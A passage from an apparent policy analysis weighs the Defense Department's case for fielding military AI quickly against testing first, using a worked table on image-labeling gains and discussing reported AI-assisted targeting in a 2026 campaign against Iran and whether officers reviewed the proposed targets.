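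The department replies that waiting also harms people. Emil Michael, the under secretary who now oversees the CDAO, said that "speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Hegseth has complained of staffing and committee cycles that take months or years. If a tool would help analysts find launchers, then during each month of testing they miss launchers they could have found with it.

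The strength of this reply depends on what happens after fielding. Suppose analysts label 10,000 images a month, and a new tool has an 80% chance of increasing the number of correct labels by 1,000 a month and a 20% chance of reducing it by 1,000. A two-month test would show whether the tool improves or worsens their labeling.

| Approach | Average gain in right labels over a year |
|---|---|
| Field the tool at once and never notice if it does harm | 7,200 |
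| Test it for two months, then field it only if it helps | 8,000 |
| Field it at once and withdraw it after two months if it does harm | 9,200 |

Fielding the tool at once is the best choice if monitoring is good, and it remains better than testing as long as reviewers notice any harm within eight months. Without monitoring, it is the worst choice. The department's argument for speed therefore makes monitoring more important. Three components did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems, which is a problem for the department's own case as well as a concern for its critics.

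The calculation treats every wrong label as equally bad and assumes that officials can stop the harm by withdrawing the tool. Neither assumption holds for strikes, and withdrawing the tool later cannot undo a strike on a wrong target. Kane and Chaudhry report that in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran, Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude through the Maven Smart System to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

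The department also argues that people gain confidence by using AI, so it wants operators to have tools early. Research on drivers and on automation in general suggests that use builds confidence in bad tools as well as good ones, unless people find out when the machine was wrong. Fast feedback from the field could supply that information if somebody checks the outputs and tells operators which errors they missed.

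The campaign's speed is consistent with officers having examined every target properly, but also with their having approved most of them unread. Checking 1,000 targets for ten minutes each would take about 167 hours of work, which seven people on duty around the clock could finish in a day. To find out whether the officers' confidence was justified, an evaluator would need to know how many of the proposed targets were wrong and how many of those the officers rejected.
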